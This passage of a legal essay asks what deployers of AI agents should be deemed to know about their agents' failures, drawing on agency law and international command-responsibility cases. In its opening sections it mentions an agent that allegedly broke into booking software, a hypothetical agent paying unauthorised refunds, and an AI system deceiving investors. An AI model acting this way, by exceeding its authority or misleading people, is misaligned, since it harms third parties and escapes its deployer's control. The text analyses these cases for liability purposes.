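# What deployers of AI agents should be deemed to know about their failures

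## What does it mean to be deemed to know?

Courts sometimes treat a person as knowing a fact that the person did not know, or claims not to have known. Lawyers call this constructive knowledge. It usually rests on something the person had already heard or had a duty to find out. Companies cannot avoid the idea, because a company has no mind and a court must decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, calls attributing one person's knowledge to another a harmless legal fiction, because people recognise it as a way of assigning responsibility and not as a theory of how minds work.

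AI agents make it harder to decide what an organisation knew, because an agent may do something wrong without any employee seeing it. The organisation can then truthfully say that nobody there knew. Whether that defence should succeed depends on what the law counts as knowing.

### AI agents and the people behind them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, accounts or other software, with little human direction at each step. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) calls an ordinary language model a "copilot" that produces text or images on request, and an agent an "autopilot". A person sets a goal, and the agent makes a plan and carries it out with search engines, spreadsheets, a web browser or other programs.

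Definitions of an AI agent differ on borderline cases. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of thirty widely used agents, sets four requirements without entering the philosophical debate. A system must work with little oversight, break high-level goals into parts, change things in its surroundings directly, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. In practice, this means it must be able to make at least three tool calls without human help and write to a computer as well as read from it, among other things. The ability to write to a computer matters most for liability, because a chatbot's bad answer often does its damage when a human acts on it, whereas an agent can do the damage directly, for instance by breaking into a website.

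A developer trains the model or builds the agent. A deployer is an organisation that uses the agent in its own operations or services, so a developer that runs its own agent is also a deployer. An individual user gives an agent tasks for private purposes. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes one such user, an Australian who wanted a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took somebody else's place. The EU's AI Act draws similar lines. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which lists the Act's definitions, describes a "provider" as a party that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" is a party that uses a system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional use. The Act's deployer can be a single person, such as a sole trader.

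Several organisations are often involved in one product. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Other companies build software around those models, and still others deploy it. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, a companion page to the survey, concludes that no single entity in this chain bears clear responsibility. The developer runs the tests and the deployer receives the complaints, and neither necessarily sees what the other has. The Index found no published results from internal safety testing for 25 of the 30 agents, so a deployer may have no public way to learn of a weakness that the developer has already measured.

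### The ladder of mental states

Suppose an online marketplace uses an AI agent to handle buyers' complaints. The agent is authorized to refund a buyer only after the buyer has returned the goods, and each refund comes out of the seller's account. The agent starts refunding buyers who have returned nothing. The sellers want their money back, and the marketplace replies that it didn't know the agent was doing this.

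That reply is weakest against actual knowledge, which means awareness of the fact in question. A claimant can prove it directly or ask the court to infer it from the circumstances. Under the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes in the United States, a person knows of a circumstance if they are aware that it exists, and knows of a result if they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. A marketplace manager who reads the ledger and sees payments to buyers who returned nothing has actual knowledge of those payments.

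Wilful blindness covers the person who deliberately avoids gaining actual knowledge. The leading American test comes from *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent dispute over deep fryers, reproduced on FindLaw. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied a rival's fryer, then hired a lawyer to look for patents without mentioning the copying. The US Supreme Court held that a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha met both conditions. So would a manager who thinks the agent is probably making wrongful payments and cancels the monthly reconciliation to avoid finding out. The *Model Penal Code* is looser because it requires no deliberate steps to stay ignorant. Awareness of a high probability is enough for knowledge unless the person actually believes the fact to be false.

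Recklessness means going ahead despite awareness of a serious and unjustified risk. A manager is reckless if they hear from the developer that the agent sometimes skips the check on returns but raise its refund limit before the holiday sales anyway. The lower court in *Global-Tech* had treated deliberate indifference to a known risk as a form of actual knowledge, but the Supreme Court rejected that view. Knowing that something might be true differs from being nearly sure of it and choosing not to find out.

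A person has reason to know of a risk if they hold facts from which a reasonable person would infer it, even if they never noticed the risk themselves. DeMott's example is an estate agent who sees small piles of sawdust around a building's foundations and, not wanting to delay the sale, makes no further check for termites. The estate agent understands what the sawdust means, so the case is close to wilful blindness, but a claimant would not have to prove a motive for failing to check. The marketplace has reason to know if a manager sees refunds double in a month while returns stay flat.

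Now suppose the estate agent never visits the building, so nobody has seen sawdust or any other warning. The estate agent still should have known about the termites if there was a duty to inspect, because an inspection would have revealed them. In the same way, the marketplace should have known about the refunds if nobody there ever compared refunds with returns and a careful business would have done so. For deployers, the step from "reason to know" to "should have known" is probably the most important on the ladder, because the organisation no longer needs to have held any warning, but the claimant has to establish that it had a duty to investigate.

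Under strict liability, the marketplace repays the sellers regardless of what anyone there knew or could have found out. Whether companies should face this rule for their agents is disputed, but the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law, at least if judges regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and arguments about carelessness quickly turn to what the company knew.

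The grades of knowledge are less distinct in practice than in theory. DeMott notes that one English court counted five, the lowest being knowledge of circumstances that would put an honest and reasonable person on inquiry. A seller's lawyer would probably plead several at once and see which the evidence supports.

### Three questions inside one plea

An organisation that says "We did not know" may mean that it never had the information, that the information was too vague to act on, or that it acted and the failure happened anyway. Each defence needs different evidence.

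A business can be treated as having information that nobody there has read. The Kansas Legislature's *Knowledge and notice* (2023), a section of the state's business law, distinguishes knowing a fact from having notice of it. A person has notice of a fact if they know it, receive a notification of it, or have reason to know it from the facts known to them at the time. A notification can take effect when it is properly delivered to the person's place of business or to another address they offer for communications. Under this approach, a seller's complaint sent to the marketplace's complaints inbox could put the marketplace on notice before anyone opened it. The definition does not include a "should have known" standard, so a business that held no relevant facts and received no message has no notice, even if its ignorance was careless.

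It is harder to say how specific the knowledge must be. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, imagines a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. The robot was designed to recognise and avoid people, it had harmed nobody in an enormous number of tests, and no one can say why it failed. Its makers could argue that they could not have foreseen the injury, but the law of negligence does not require anyone to foresee the exact mechanism. It is foreseeable that a robot sharing a home with an infant might hurt the child somehow, even if the chance is tiny. The Law Commission recognises that this reasoning might make every harm foreseeable, since with AI "unexpected outcomes are expected".

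The same problem arises for notice. Everyone who deploys an AI agent knows that agents make mistakes. If that general awareness counted as notice of each mistake, deployers would face something close to strict liability. But almost no warning would qualify if it had to describe the exact failure, including the agent, the buyer and the amount. Most real disputes will be about information between these extremes, such as a report that the agent pays refunds without checking returns.

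Even an organisation that knew of a specific fault may not be liable, because it may have responded well. The harm was foreseeable, but the robot's makers would not be in breach of duty if they had taken all reasonable precautions. Likewise, a marketplace that withdraws the agent's access to payments on the day of the first complaint may have done everything the law requires, even though it knew about the fault. A marketplace with the same knowledge that adds a sentence to the agent's instructions and never checks whether the payments stopped is in a much weaker position.

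### Criminal fault, civil fault and organisations

A criminal conviction condemns and punishes, while a civil judgment mostly shifts a loss from one party to another. Criminal law therefore has stricter requirements, including a higher standard of proof. In England and Wales, a civil claimant typically has to show that the case is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

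Criminal law usually also requires a guiltier state of mind. Where a statute does not specify the mental state, the *Model Penal Code* sets recklessness as the minimum. Negligence suffices only where the law provides for it, and then the failure to perceive the risk must be a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness. The Code confines liability without fault mainly to minor violations and to offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended it. So the marketplace's failure to compare refunds with returns might well support a civil claim by the sellers but fall far short of a crime.

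Civil law, however, is more lenient towards claimants in some claims than in others. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is a 2026 legal statement on harms that nobody intended. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, it concludes that a business cannot escape responsibility merely because a chatbot produced the false information. But deceit, the civil wrong of deliberately misleading someone, still depends on the defendant's state of mind. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the Taskforce's view is that a person is liable in deceit for an AI system's statement only if they knew enough about what it would contain and intended others to act on it, or were reckless about its truth.

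All these mental states belong to human beings, but the defendant is often an organisation. The Law Commission explains that, unless a statute provides another route, a company is guilty of most crimes only if the court can attribute to it the acts and state of mind of a relevant person. The civil law of agency, which uses "agent" in the older sense of a person who acts on another's behalf, is more generous to outsiders. Under it, an employee's knowledge can bind the company even if the employee told no one. DeMott justifies this on the grounds that subordinates may withhold bad news because they sense that the boss would rather not hear it, and an outsider could seldom prove this unspoken understanding.

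Both routes begin with a person who knew something. The Law Commission gives an example in which nobody did. A company lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors, and no employee reads them before they go out. The system sends false statements after training itself, in effect, on what persuades people to sign. English law makes it an offence to induce an investment agreement by knowingly or recklessly making a false statement, but the AI system cannot commit the offence because it is not a legal person. What the system "learned" does not count as the company's knowledge either, because the legal test is what a relevant person knew. The prosecution would have to prove that the company knew of the false statements, or that it knew of the risk and unreasonably took it. The Law Commission thinks both could be difficult to prove. The case would look quite different if a director had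 read a test report in which the same system made false statements to simulated investors.

International criminal tribunals faced a similar gap in far graver cases. They judged military and civilian superiors who had not ordered the crimes, and were sometimes far from where they happened, but were in charge of the people who committed them. The tribunals therefore examined closely who had effective control and what information put that person on notice. They did so under criminal law, where a plea of ignorance carries the most weight.

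## How did tribunals decide who was in effective control?

Before a tribunal asked what a commander knew about crimes, it had to establish that he could have done something about them. Someone who learned of a massacre but had no power over the killers could not be held responsible as their superior.

To establish command responsibility, prosecutors must prove three elements beyond reasonable doubt. The accused must have been the superior of the people who committed the crime. He must have known, or had reason to know, that they were about to commit it or had already done so. And he must have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish those responsible. This list comes from paragraph 59 of *Prosecutor v. Sefer Halilović* (2007), an appeal judgment of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), the UN court that tried crimes from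 the wars of the 1990s. The superior need not have ordered the crime. Ordering it is a separate basis for guilt, so command responsibility matters most for superiors who failed to act.

### The Čelebići camp

The leading judgment on control is the ICTY's *Prosecutor v Zejnil Delalic, Zdravko Mucic, Hazim Delic and Esad Landžo* (2001), which lawyers call Čelebići after a prison camp in central Bosnia. In 1992 Bosnian Muslim and Bosnian Croat forces took over villages in the area and held Bosnian Serbs at the camp, where staff killed, tortured and sexually assaulted detainees. Prosecutors said the guards' superiors included Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp, and Zejnil Delalić, who coordinated forces in the region and later commanded a formation called Tactical Group 1.

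Mucić's lawyers pointed out that no document had appointed him. They argued that a person without formal (*de jure*) authority should be held responsible for others' crimes only if his actual (*de facto*) authority was of the same kind as an official commander's. The appeal judges agreed that an informal superior needs "substantially similar powers of control" (paragraph 197), but they did not require him to have a title. Armies in wars like this one form in a hurry, and their command structures may be primitive. A tribunal that required a letter of appointment could not hold people responsible if they had exercised all of a commander's powers without being formally appointed (paragraph 193).

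The judges defined effective control at paragraph 256 as the "material ability to prevent or punish criminal conduct", however the superior exercises it. "Material" means real or practical. In some circumstances, it is enough for a superior to report to the competent authorities rather than punish the perpetrator himself (paragraph 190). The perpetrator does not have to be directly below him in the chain of command (paragraph 252). In a later passage that the Case Matrix Network reproduces, the appeal judges held that control may run through any number of intermediaries. Remoteness matters only as evidence of whether the superior had the power to prevent or punish.

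The evidence against Mucić was mostly about daily life in the camp (paragraph 206). He controlled the guards, arranged transfers of detainees, sorted them for release or continued detention, and had authority to release them. His deputy told detainees that Mucić was the commander. His own defence made some of the most damaging points when it said that discipline was far better when he was there, that he had used his limited authority to prevent crimes, and that offenders tried to hide their conduct from him. His lawyers also argued that his kindnesses to detainees showed compassion and strength of character rather than command. The judges replied that the acts might well have been compassionate but were still evidence of his powers (paragraph 213).

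Delalić's official roles made him look more important. Prosecutors said that he had acted for the War Presidency, for the supreme command in Sarajevo and for the commission that investigated prisoners, and that he had issued orders about how the prison should function. They also said that the trial judges had found that he knew of the ill-treatment (paragraph 243). They could not show that the guards answered to him, so they argued that "substantial influence" over the perpetrators should be enough.

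The appeal judges rejected this. They doubted whether influence, in its ordinary sense, involves control (paragraph 257), and they found too little support in state practice or earlier judgments for convicting people on that basis (paragraph 266). Prosecutors had relied on trials after the Second World War, including the Roechling case, in which a court convicted German steel executives over the abuse of forced labourers. One of the executives, von Gemmingen-Hornberg, was Hermann Roechling's son-in-law, and prosecutors took his conviction to rest on his powers of persuasion. The appeal judges gave more weight to his job than to his family tie. He was president of the company's directorate and its works manager, and he dealt with the Gestapo about the works police, whose chief he had appointed. He could not formally give the works police orders, but he had real power over the workers' conditions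 (paragraph 263).

The trial court had sentenced Mucić to seven years and acquitted Delalić. The ICTY's *Appeal Judgement in the Čelebići Case* (2001), a summary that the presiding judge read out in court, records that the appeal judges upheld the acquittal but sent Mucić's sentence back for possible adjustment on other grounds. Prosecutors lost the case against Delalić even though they could point to a finding that he knew, because under this doctrine knowledge creates no duty in a person who lacks control.

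### Formal power and the evidence behind it

A formal title was not always enough to establish effective control. The Čelebići judges wrote that a court may presume control from formal power unless there is proof to the contrary. In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Enver Hadžihasanović and Amir Kubura* (2008), Hadžihasanović, a corps commander in the Bosnian army, argued that this forced the accused to disprove his own guilt. The appeal judges answered that formal authority gives a court a reasonable basis for assuming control, but that prosecutors must still prove control beyond reasonable doubt if the accused disputes it (paragraph 21). They gave the example of Vidoje Blagojević, an officer who commanded every member of his brigade on paper but who, the trial court found, had no effective control over one of them, Momir Nikolić.

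The harder part of Hadžihasanović's appeal concerned the El Mujahedin detachment, a unit of foreign and local volunteers that fought alongside his corps. The trial judges had convicted him over murder and cruel treatment at the detachment's camp in Orašac. The IRMCT, which took over the tribunal's remaining work, publishes extracts from the appeal judges' reasoning on the *Superior responsibility* page of its case-law database. The appeal judges thought the detachment's part in several of the corps' operations might show only cooperation (paragraphs 209–210). The corps had chosen to use the detachment and had benefited from it, which might justify some other form of responsibility but did not make the fighters Hadžihasanović's subordinates (paragraph 213). The trial judges had also noted that nobody else had authority over the detachment. The appeal judges held that a court cannot establish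 control "by process of elimination" (paragraph 217), and they overturned the Orašac convictions.

That last point is uncomfortable because it means an armed group can commit crimes for which no superior is held responsible. The tribunal preferred that outcome to convicting whoever was closest to the perpetrators.

To decide whether the accused had effective control, judges look at whether people obeyed his orders, whether he could discipline them or start proceedings against them, whether he could remove them from their posts, and whether he controlled the resources they depended on. They also consider his official position, how he came to hold it and the tasks he actually performed. These factors are evidence, not legal requirements, and none is decisive. Each matters only to the extent that it helps show he had the power to prevent crimes, punish them or start proceedings over them.

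The IRMCT extracts refer to the power to give orders "and have them executed" (paragraph 199), since anyone can issue an order. A commander whose soldiers disobey him may still have effective control. He may have to use force against them, and the judges thought that his ability to do so might even demonstrate control (paragraph 228).

This kind of evidence was not enough to prove effective control in Sefer Halilović's case. He had led the Bosnian army until June 1993, when the president appointed Rasim Delić above him as its commander. In September 1993 soldiers in the village of Grabovica killed thirteen people who were taking no part in the fighting. Prosecutors alleged that Halilović commanded the operation the soldiers were part of. The trial judges found that he was leading an inspection team, which coordinated and monitored units and reported to Delić. He issued orders, but they carried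 out Delić's instructions. One subordinate commander disobeyed him, and another waited for Delić to confirm an order before acting on it. The trial judges accepted that Halilović had some influence as a founder of the army but found that he did not have effective control, and the ICTY appeal judges saw no error in that (paragraphs 67–73).

Prosecutors also relied on the fact that, after the killings, Halilović told a member of his team, Namik Džanković, to gather information and report to the command in Sarajevo. A power to start an investigation can be evidence of control, but Džanković belonged to the army's security service, which had its own duty to investigate. He had already sent a first report to his superiors in that service. Delić then ordered Halilović to isolate the perpetrators, but the order came three days after the murders and did not prove what power Halilović had when they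 happened (paragraphs 190–192). The appeal judges concluded that a reasonable court could find that Halilović's ability to investigate and write reports fell short of control (paragraph 194).

More generally, the judges required the accused to have both the power to intervene and a position above the perpetrator in some kind of hierarchy, formal or informal. A police officer, for example, may be able to prevent and punish crimes throughout a district without being the superior of every criminal in it (paragraph 59).

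Prosecutors built their case against Halilović on his alleged role as commander of the operation. The appeal judges refused to let them argue afterwards that he had control through his team leadership or seniority instead (paragraph 198). His acquittal therefore does not rule out that the leader of an inspection team could have effective control.

### The director of a tea factory

The ICTY held in Čelebići (para. 197) that the same rules apply to civilians, but only if their control over subordinates is similar in degree to a military commander's. In an earlier case that the Case Matrix Network quotes, trial judges asked whether the civilian could give orders to prevent an offence and could sanction the offenders. A manager with a staff might meet that test.

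The case closest to an ordinary business is *The Prosecutor versus Alfred Musema* (2000), a trial judgment of the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR), which the UN set up after the 1994 genocide. Musema was director of the Gisovu Tea Factory. At paragraph 880, the judges found that he had legal and financial control over its employees, particularly because he could appoint and remove them. He could therefore have dismissed, or threatened to dismiss, any employee he identified as a perpetrator. He could also have tried to stop attackers from using the factory's vehicles and uniforms. The judges thus considered how he could have used an employer's ordinary powers over staff and company property to prevent or punish the killings.

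The ICTR's *Legal Findings*, a part of the same judgment, applies this to one attack after another. On 26 April 1994 Musema arrived at Gitwa Hill in a factory vehicle, armed and accompanied by employees in blue company uniforms, and led an attack on Tutsi refugees. Factory pick-ups carried attackers to Rwirambo Hill, and employees were among the attackers who killed thousands of people at Muyira Hill on 13 May. The judges held him responsible as a superior for what the employees did. They refused to do so where the link to the factory was missing. They found that he had raped a woman at Muyira and had encouraged four other men to rape her, but no one had shown that those men worked for him, so he did not answer for them as their superior. (The appeal judges later overturned the finding of rape on new evidence.)

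*Musema* shows that employment can create effective control, and that a court will look at hiring, firing and company property to find it. But according to the ICTR's summary of the judgment, the factory was a public enterprise, and a presidential decree had made Musema its director in 1984. He also led several of the attacks and fired into crowds, so the judges convicted him for his own acts as well, and they inferred what he knew from his presence. The case is therefore a weak guide to how a court would treat a director who stayed in the office while employees committed atrocities elsewhere.

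### What a distant commander can be expected to do

Control also determines how much a superior has to do. The ICTY explained in *Halilović* that "reasonable" measures are those within the superior's material powers (paragraph 63). A commander may therefore have enough control to count as a superior but limited means of acting on what he hears.

The most disputed decision on effective control is the *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018) of the International Criminal Court (ICC), a permanent court created by a treaty, the Rome Statute. Bemba led the MLC, a Congolese political party with its own army. In October 2002 he sent troops to the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president fight a rebellion, and over the following months those troops murdered, raped and pillaged. The trial judges convicted him in 2016 as the troops' commander. He had taken some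 measures, including setting up inquiries, but the judges considered these inadequate.

The appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two, holding that some of the crimes fell outside the charges and that the trial judges had misjudged his response to the rest. Commanders do not have to take "every single conceivable measure", regardless of proportionality and feasibility (paragraph 8). A court must identify what the commander should have done in the circumstances, not just compare the crimes with a list of things he might hypothetically have done (paragraph 7). *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice* (2018), a blog post, quotes the majority's further holding that a commander who sets up an independent inquiry must let it do its work, and that a court cannot fault his measures merely because others executed them poorly (paragraph 180).

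In the most contested passage, paragraph 191, the majority criticised the trial judges for not fully appreciating the limits on Bemba as "a remote commander sending troops to a foreign country". In announcing the acquittal, the ICC specified that these were limits on his ability to investigate and prosecute. The majority's point was that a commander with effective control may still be unable to do certain things from another country. They did not find that Bemba lacked effective control over his troops.

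Judges Monageng and Hofmański dissented, writing that they would have confirmed the conviction (ICC, 2018). Judge Eboe-Osuji, who was in the majority, agreed only with "the essence" of its reasons. One contributor to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* objects that the Rome Statute requires "all necessary and reasonable measures", and that the majority set quite a low standard for such demanding words. Amnesty International argues in *Making sense of command responsibility* that the judgment does not adequately address the issues raised by its reasoning about remoteness.

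The critics seem to have the stronger general argument about distance. Distance does not obviously stop a commander from recalling his own soldiers or replacing their officers, though it does make it harder to interview witnesses or secure evidence in a country where another government is in charge. A commander who sends troops abroad has also chosen the distance himself. The majority's demand that a court name the specific step the commander should have taken is much easier to defend. Without it, any superior could be convicted with hindsight, since there is always something more he might have tried.

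### The other "effective control" test

International law also uses "effective control" for the different question of when a state is responsible for what an armed group does. The answer comes mainly from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states and does not try individuals.

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ considered whether abuses by the contras could be attributed to the United States, which had financed, trained and equipped these rebels and helped them plan operations against Nicaragua's government. The court held that such support, even if decisive, was not enough. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the military or paramilitary operations in which the abuses took place (paragraph 115).

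The ICTY applied a looser test in its *Tadić* appeal judgment of 1999. It had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb forces were acting on behalf of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia. For an organised military group, the judges required only "overall control". A state has this if it equips or finances the group and also coordinates or helps to plan its general military activity (paragraph 131). The state need not direct each operation. The judges in Čelebići reaffirmed this test and applied it to Yugoslavia, but they applied effective control to Mucić and Delalić.

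The ICJ returned to the question in 2007, when it decided Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. It accepted that overall control might be a suitable test for classifying a war (paragraph 404), but not for making a state responsible for a group's acts. For that, Bosnia had to show that Serbia had given instructions for, or exercised effective control over, each operation in which the violations occurred (paragraph 400). The court reasoned that the looser test would stretch a state's responsibility too far beyond its own conduct (paragraph 406). It therefore did not attribute to Serbia the massacre at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed thousands of men and boys in July 1995.

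If a claimant meets the ICJ's test, the group's acts are attributed to the state, rather as an employee's knowledge can be attributed to a company. Under command responsibility, the killing remains the soldiers' crime and the superior is liable for failing to prevent or punish it, although the gravity of their crime still affects his sentence. The ICJ's test also requires the state to have directed or controlled the operation itself, whereas a commander can be liable for an operation he had no part in, because he had the power to stop it or punish it afterwards. Anyone who borrows the phrase "effective control" for another field has to decide which of these meanings they intend.

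The 2007 judgment also contains a finding closer to command responsibility. Although the massacre was not Serbia's act, the ICJ held that Serbia had broken its own duty under the Genocide Convention to try to prevent it. The extent of that duty depended largely on Serbia's capacity to influence the people likely to commit genocide (paragraph 430). Influence therefore counted heavily against a state, though it had not been enough to convict Delalić. Bosnia had to prove only that Serbia was aware, or should normally have been aware, of a serious danger of genocide, not that Serbia was certain it would happen (paragraph 432).

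## What information put a commander on notice?

A superior with effective control was guilty only if he also knew, or had reason to know, of his subordinates' crimes. Few commanders admitted to either. Courts that tried them soon after the Second World War sometimes inferred knowledge from the number of crimes. Later judges asked what information had reached the accused, and the ICTY's appeal judges worked out over several cases how much was enough to put him on notice.

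### From the scale of the crimes to the reports at headquarters

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japan's 14th Army Group in the Philippines from October 1944 until September 1945. His troops committed murder and rape on a large scale in that time, and a US military commission sentenced him to death in December 1945. The ICTY judges quoted the commission's reasoning in Čelebići (paragraph 228). The commission thought it absurd to consider a commander a murderer because one of his soldiers commits a murder, but said he could be criminally liable if such crimes were widespread and he made no effective attempt "to discover and control the criminal acts". This reasoning relies on the extent of the crimes and the commander's inaction, not on any report he had received.

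In *In re Yamashita* (1946), the US Supreme Court declined to intervene. The majority held that the law of war required a commander to take the measures within his power to control his troops, and it left the military authorities to weigh the evidence. Two justices dissented. Frank Murphy protested that nobody had accused Yamashita of knowing about the atrocities. He argued that American forces had done all they could to wreck Yamashita's communications and his control over his troops, and were now prosecuting him for the result. Wiley Rutledge complained that the findings were too vague to show whether Yamashita had knowingly let his troops commit crimes or had carelessly failed to discover them.

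Murphy identified the weakness in any argument that a commander must have known about crimes because they were widespread. Crimes spread easily when an army is falling apart, which is also when its commander is least likely to hear about them.

The United Nations War Crimes Commission, an Allied body that published reports on these trials, saw the same ambiguity as Rutledge. Crimes so widespread might be evidence that Yamashita knew of them, or that he had failed in a duty to find out how his troops were behaving. The Commission concluded that the law "awaits further elucidation and consolidation". In 2001, the ICTY judges read the case as one about notice, which gave it a clearer rule than the military commission had stated. They reasoned that Yamashita and his staff could hardly have stayed ignorant of the crimes for so long, so the crimes themselves should have prompted him to investigate.

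The Hostages case, which a US tribunal at Nuremberg decided in 1948, gave later judges a firmer precedent. Wilhelm List was a German field marshal who had commanded in the occupied Balkans, where German forces executed hostages in reprisal for attacks. According to the ICTY judges' summary (paragraph 229), the tribunal held that reports made to List gave him notice of the crimes, and that he should have asked for supplementary reports if those left out pertinent facts. The tribunal added that a commander of occupied territory who "fails to require and obtain complete information" neglects his duty. That language is broad, but List already had reports that should have prompted him to ask for more.

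The ICTY judges noticed the same pattern in the Roechling case. The Roechling court wrote that Hermann Roechling had a duty to keep himself informed about his forced labourers, but it also found that he could not have missed their prisoners' uniforms when he inspected his works. By 1956 the US Army's manual on the law of war linked a commander's presumed knowledge to "reports received by him" or other means of information.

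### Information that calls for inquiry

Article 86(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, turned this into a treaty rule. Superiors are responsible for a subordinate's breach if they failed to take all feasible measures within their power and either knew of the breach or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that he was committing or was going to commit it. A superior must have had some information, but he cannot avoid responsibility by failing to draw the obvious conclusion from it.

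The ICTY's Statute uses the shorter phrase "had reason to know". The appeal judges in Čelebići gave it effectively the same meaning as Article 86(2). They relied partly on the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, which had chosen the shorter phrase for its own draft code so that courts would apply an objective test.

The judges said that a superior has reason to know if he has "some general information in his possession" that puts him on notice of possible unlawful acts by his subordinates (paragraph 238). The information can be written or oral, and it need not come from a formal monitoring system. It does not have to describe a particular crime or prove that crimes are happening, but it must call for further inquiry. If the superior makes no inquiry "in spite of alarming information", the law treats him as knowing (paragraph 232). The information need only have been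 available to him, so leaving a report unread is not a defense (paragraph 239).

The judges said, as an example, that a commander may have the required knowledge if he hears that some of his soldiers have a violent or unstable character, or have been drinking before he sends them on a mission. This holds even if no one has committed a crime yet and nobody has told him which crime to expect. The Red Cross commentary on Article 86, which the judges cited, also mentions the tactical situation and the training of officers and troops. A known tendency can therefore put a commander on notice, which matters for applying this legal standard to AI agents because their test results usually describe tendencies too.

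But the example is weaker authority than it looks, because the judges wrote only that such a commander "may" have the required knowledge. It also did not decide Delalić's case. His acquittal rested on his lack of control, and prosecutors had raised the knowledge issue for its general importance. The ICTY's best-known later decisions on notice show the limits more clearly, and they concern men who had learned of actual crimes.

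### Beatings, torture and murder in one prison

Milorad Krnojelac was warden of the KP Dom, a prison in the Bosnian town of Foča, for fifteen months from April 1992. The prison held Muslim and other non-Serb civilians, and guards and soldiers beat, tortured and killed many of them. The trial judges held Krnojelac responsible as a superior for the beatings but not for torture or murder. Torture legally requires a purpose, such as extracting information or punishing the victim, and the judges were not satisfied that he had reason to know why the guards were beating people.

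In their 2003 judgment, the ICTY appeal judges agreed that notice of a lesser crime is not automatically notice of a graver one. To be on notice of the graver crime, a superior who knows of beatings must also have some information, however general, alerting him to the risk that the guards have a prohibited purpose (paragraph 155). The IRMCT's *Had reason to know standard*, a collection of extracts from appeal judgments, includes a similar ruling on genocide from the Rwanda tribunal. Under that ruling, the superior must be aware of his subordinate's criminal intent, although judges will usually infer this awareness, or reason to know, from the circumstances.

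The appeal judges found that Krnojelac had enough information about torture. He admitted knowing that the detainees were held because they were not Serbs. Detainees talked to him about their living conditions, and one, witness RJ, told him that they could hear beatings in the administration building. Guards regularly took people away for interrogation, and anyone who saw the detainees could see their injuries from the beatings. In July 1993 Krnojelac saw a guard beating Ekrem Zeković, who had tried to escape. He intervened, but the guard carried on as he was walking away. The trial judges regarded this as an isolated fact. The appeal judges accepted that it did not prove he knew of other torture, but thought that, together with everything else, it gave him reason to know (paragraphs 169–171). They therefore found him guilty over the torture as well.

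The judges also reversed his acquittal over the murders, on weaker evidence. Twenty-six detainees had died. Krnojelac knew of one suicide and one suspicious death, which he said someone had told him was a suicide. RJ had told him that people were disappearing overnight, and he had told RJ not to ask. The judges added that he went to the prison almost every working day, so he could have seen the bloodstains in the corridors and the bullet holes in the entrance walls. In the next paragraph, they wrote that he "saw the bullet holes" (paragraphs 178–179).

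That is probably a fair inference about a man who worked in the building for over a year. But a person can have the opportunity to see something and not see it. If opportunity alone were enough, "reason to know" would be very hard to distinguish from "should have known".

### Crimes that went unpunished

Krnojelac was on notice partly because he had watched a guard commit the same crime. In Hadžihasanović, the ICTY appeal judges held that it would be an error of law to treat a commander who leaves one crime unpunished as automatically having reason to know of the next (paragraph 31). The trial judges had come close to doing so. The appeal judges accepted that soldiers are likely to take impunity as acceptance, or even encouragement, and that this makes new crimes more likely. Whether a failure to punish gives the commander enough warning depends on the circumstances (paragraph 30).

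The 307th Brigade ran several detention sites in the town of Bugojno. By 18 August 1993 Hadžihasanović knew that two of the brigade's soldiers had beaten six prisoners in a furniture showroom on 5 August and that one prisoner had died. The trial judges held that he had not punished the soldiers adequately and concluded that he had reason to know of a real risk of further mistreatment at all the brigade's sites in the town.

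The appeal judges disagreed with the trial judges about the punishment. Military discipline allowed at most sixty days' detention, which was not enough for murder. But the evidence left a reasonable possibility that the brigade had also reported the case to the local prosecutor, and the two measures together would have been adequate. The appeal judges therefore also overturned the finding on knowledge, because an incident that the commander had dealt with properly did not put him on notice of later mistreatment, even though the other sites were close by and the same brigade leaders ran them (paragraph 163).

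Amir Kubura, Hadžihasanović's co-accused, led the 7th Muslim Mountain Brigade. His soldiers looted villages around Ovnak in June 1993, and he knew about it but punished nobody. On 4 November they looted the town of Vareš. The trial judges held that the looting around Ovnak gave him reason to know in advance that this might happen. The appeal judges noted that the two episodes were some five months and forty kilometres apart, and that no one had shown that his soldiers looted frequently. They contrasted this with the many warning signs available to Krnojelac (paragraphs 267–268).

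Kubura was on notice from the day of the looting in Vareš, when he received orders to stop it. He withdrew his troops the same day, which the appeal judges considered enough to prevent further looting. But three days later he ordered the seized property to be distributed among the brigade's members. The judges therefore upheld the finding that he had failed to punish the looters.

### How likely the crime must look

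Pavle Strugar, a general in the Yugoslav army, commanded its forces around Dubrovnik. He ordered an attack on Srđ, a hill beside the city, for 6 December 1991, and during the attack his artillery unlawfully shelled Dubrovnik's Old Town. The ICTY appeal judges listed what he had known beforehand (paragraph 305). His forces had already shelled the Old Town in October and November, despite orders not to. The unit closest to Srđ had probably taken part in the November shelling, still had the same commander and had plenty of artillery. Nobody had been disciplined for the earlier attacks.

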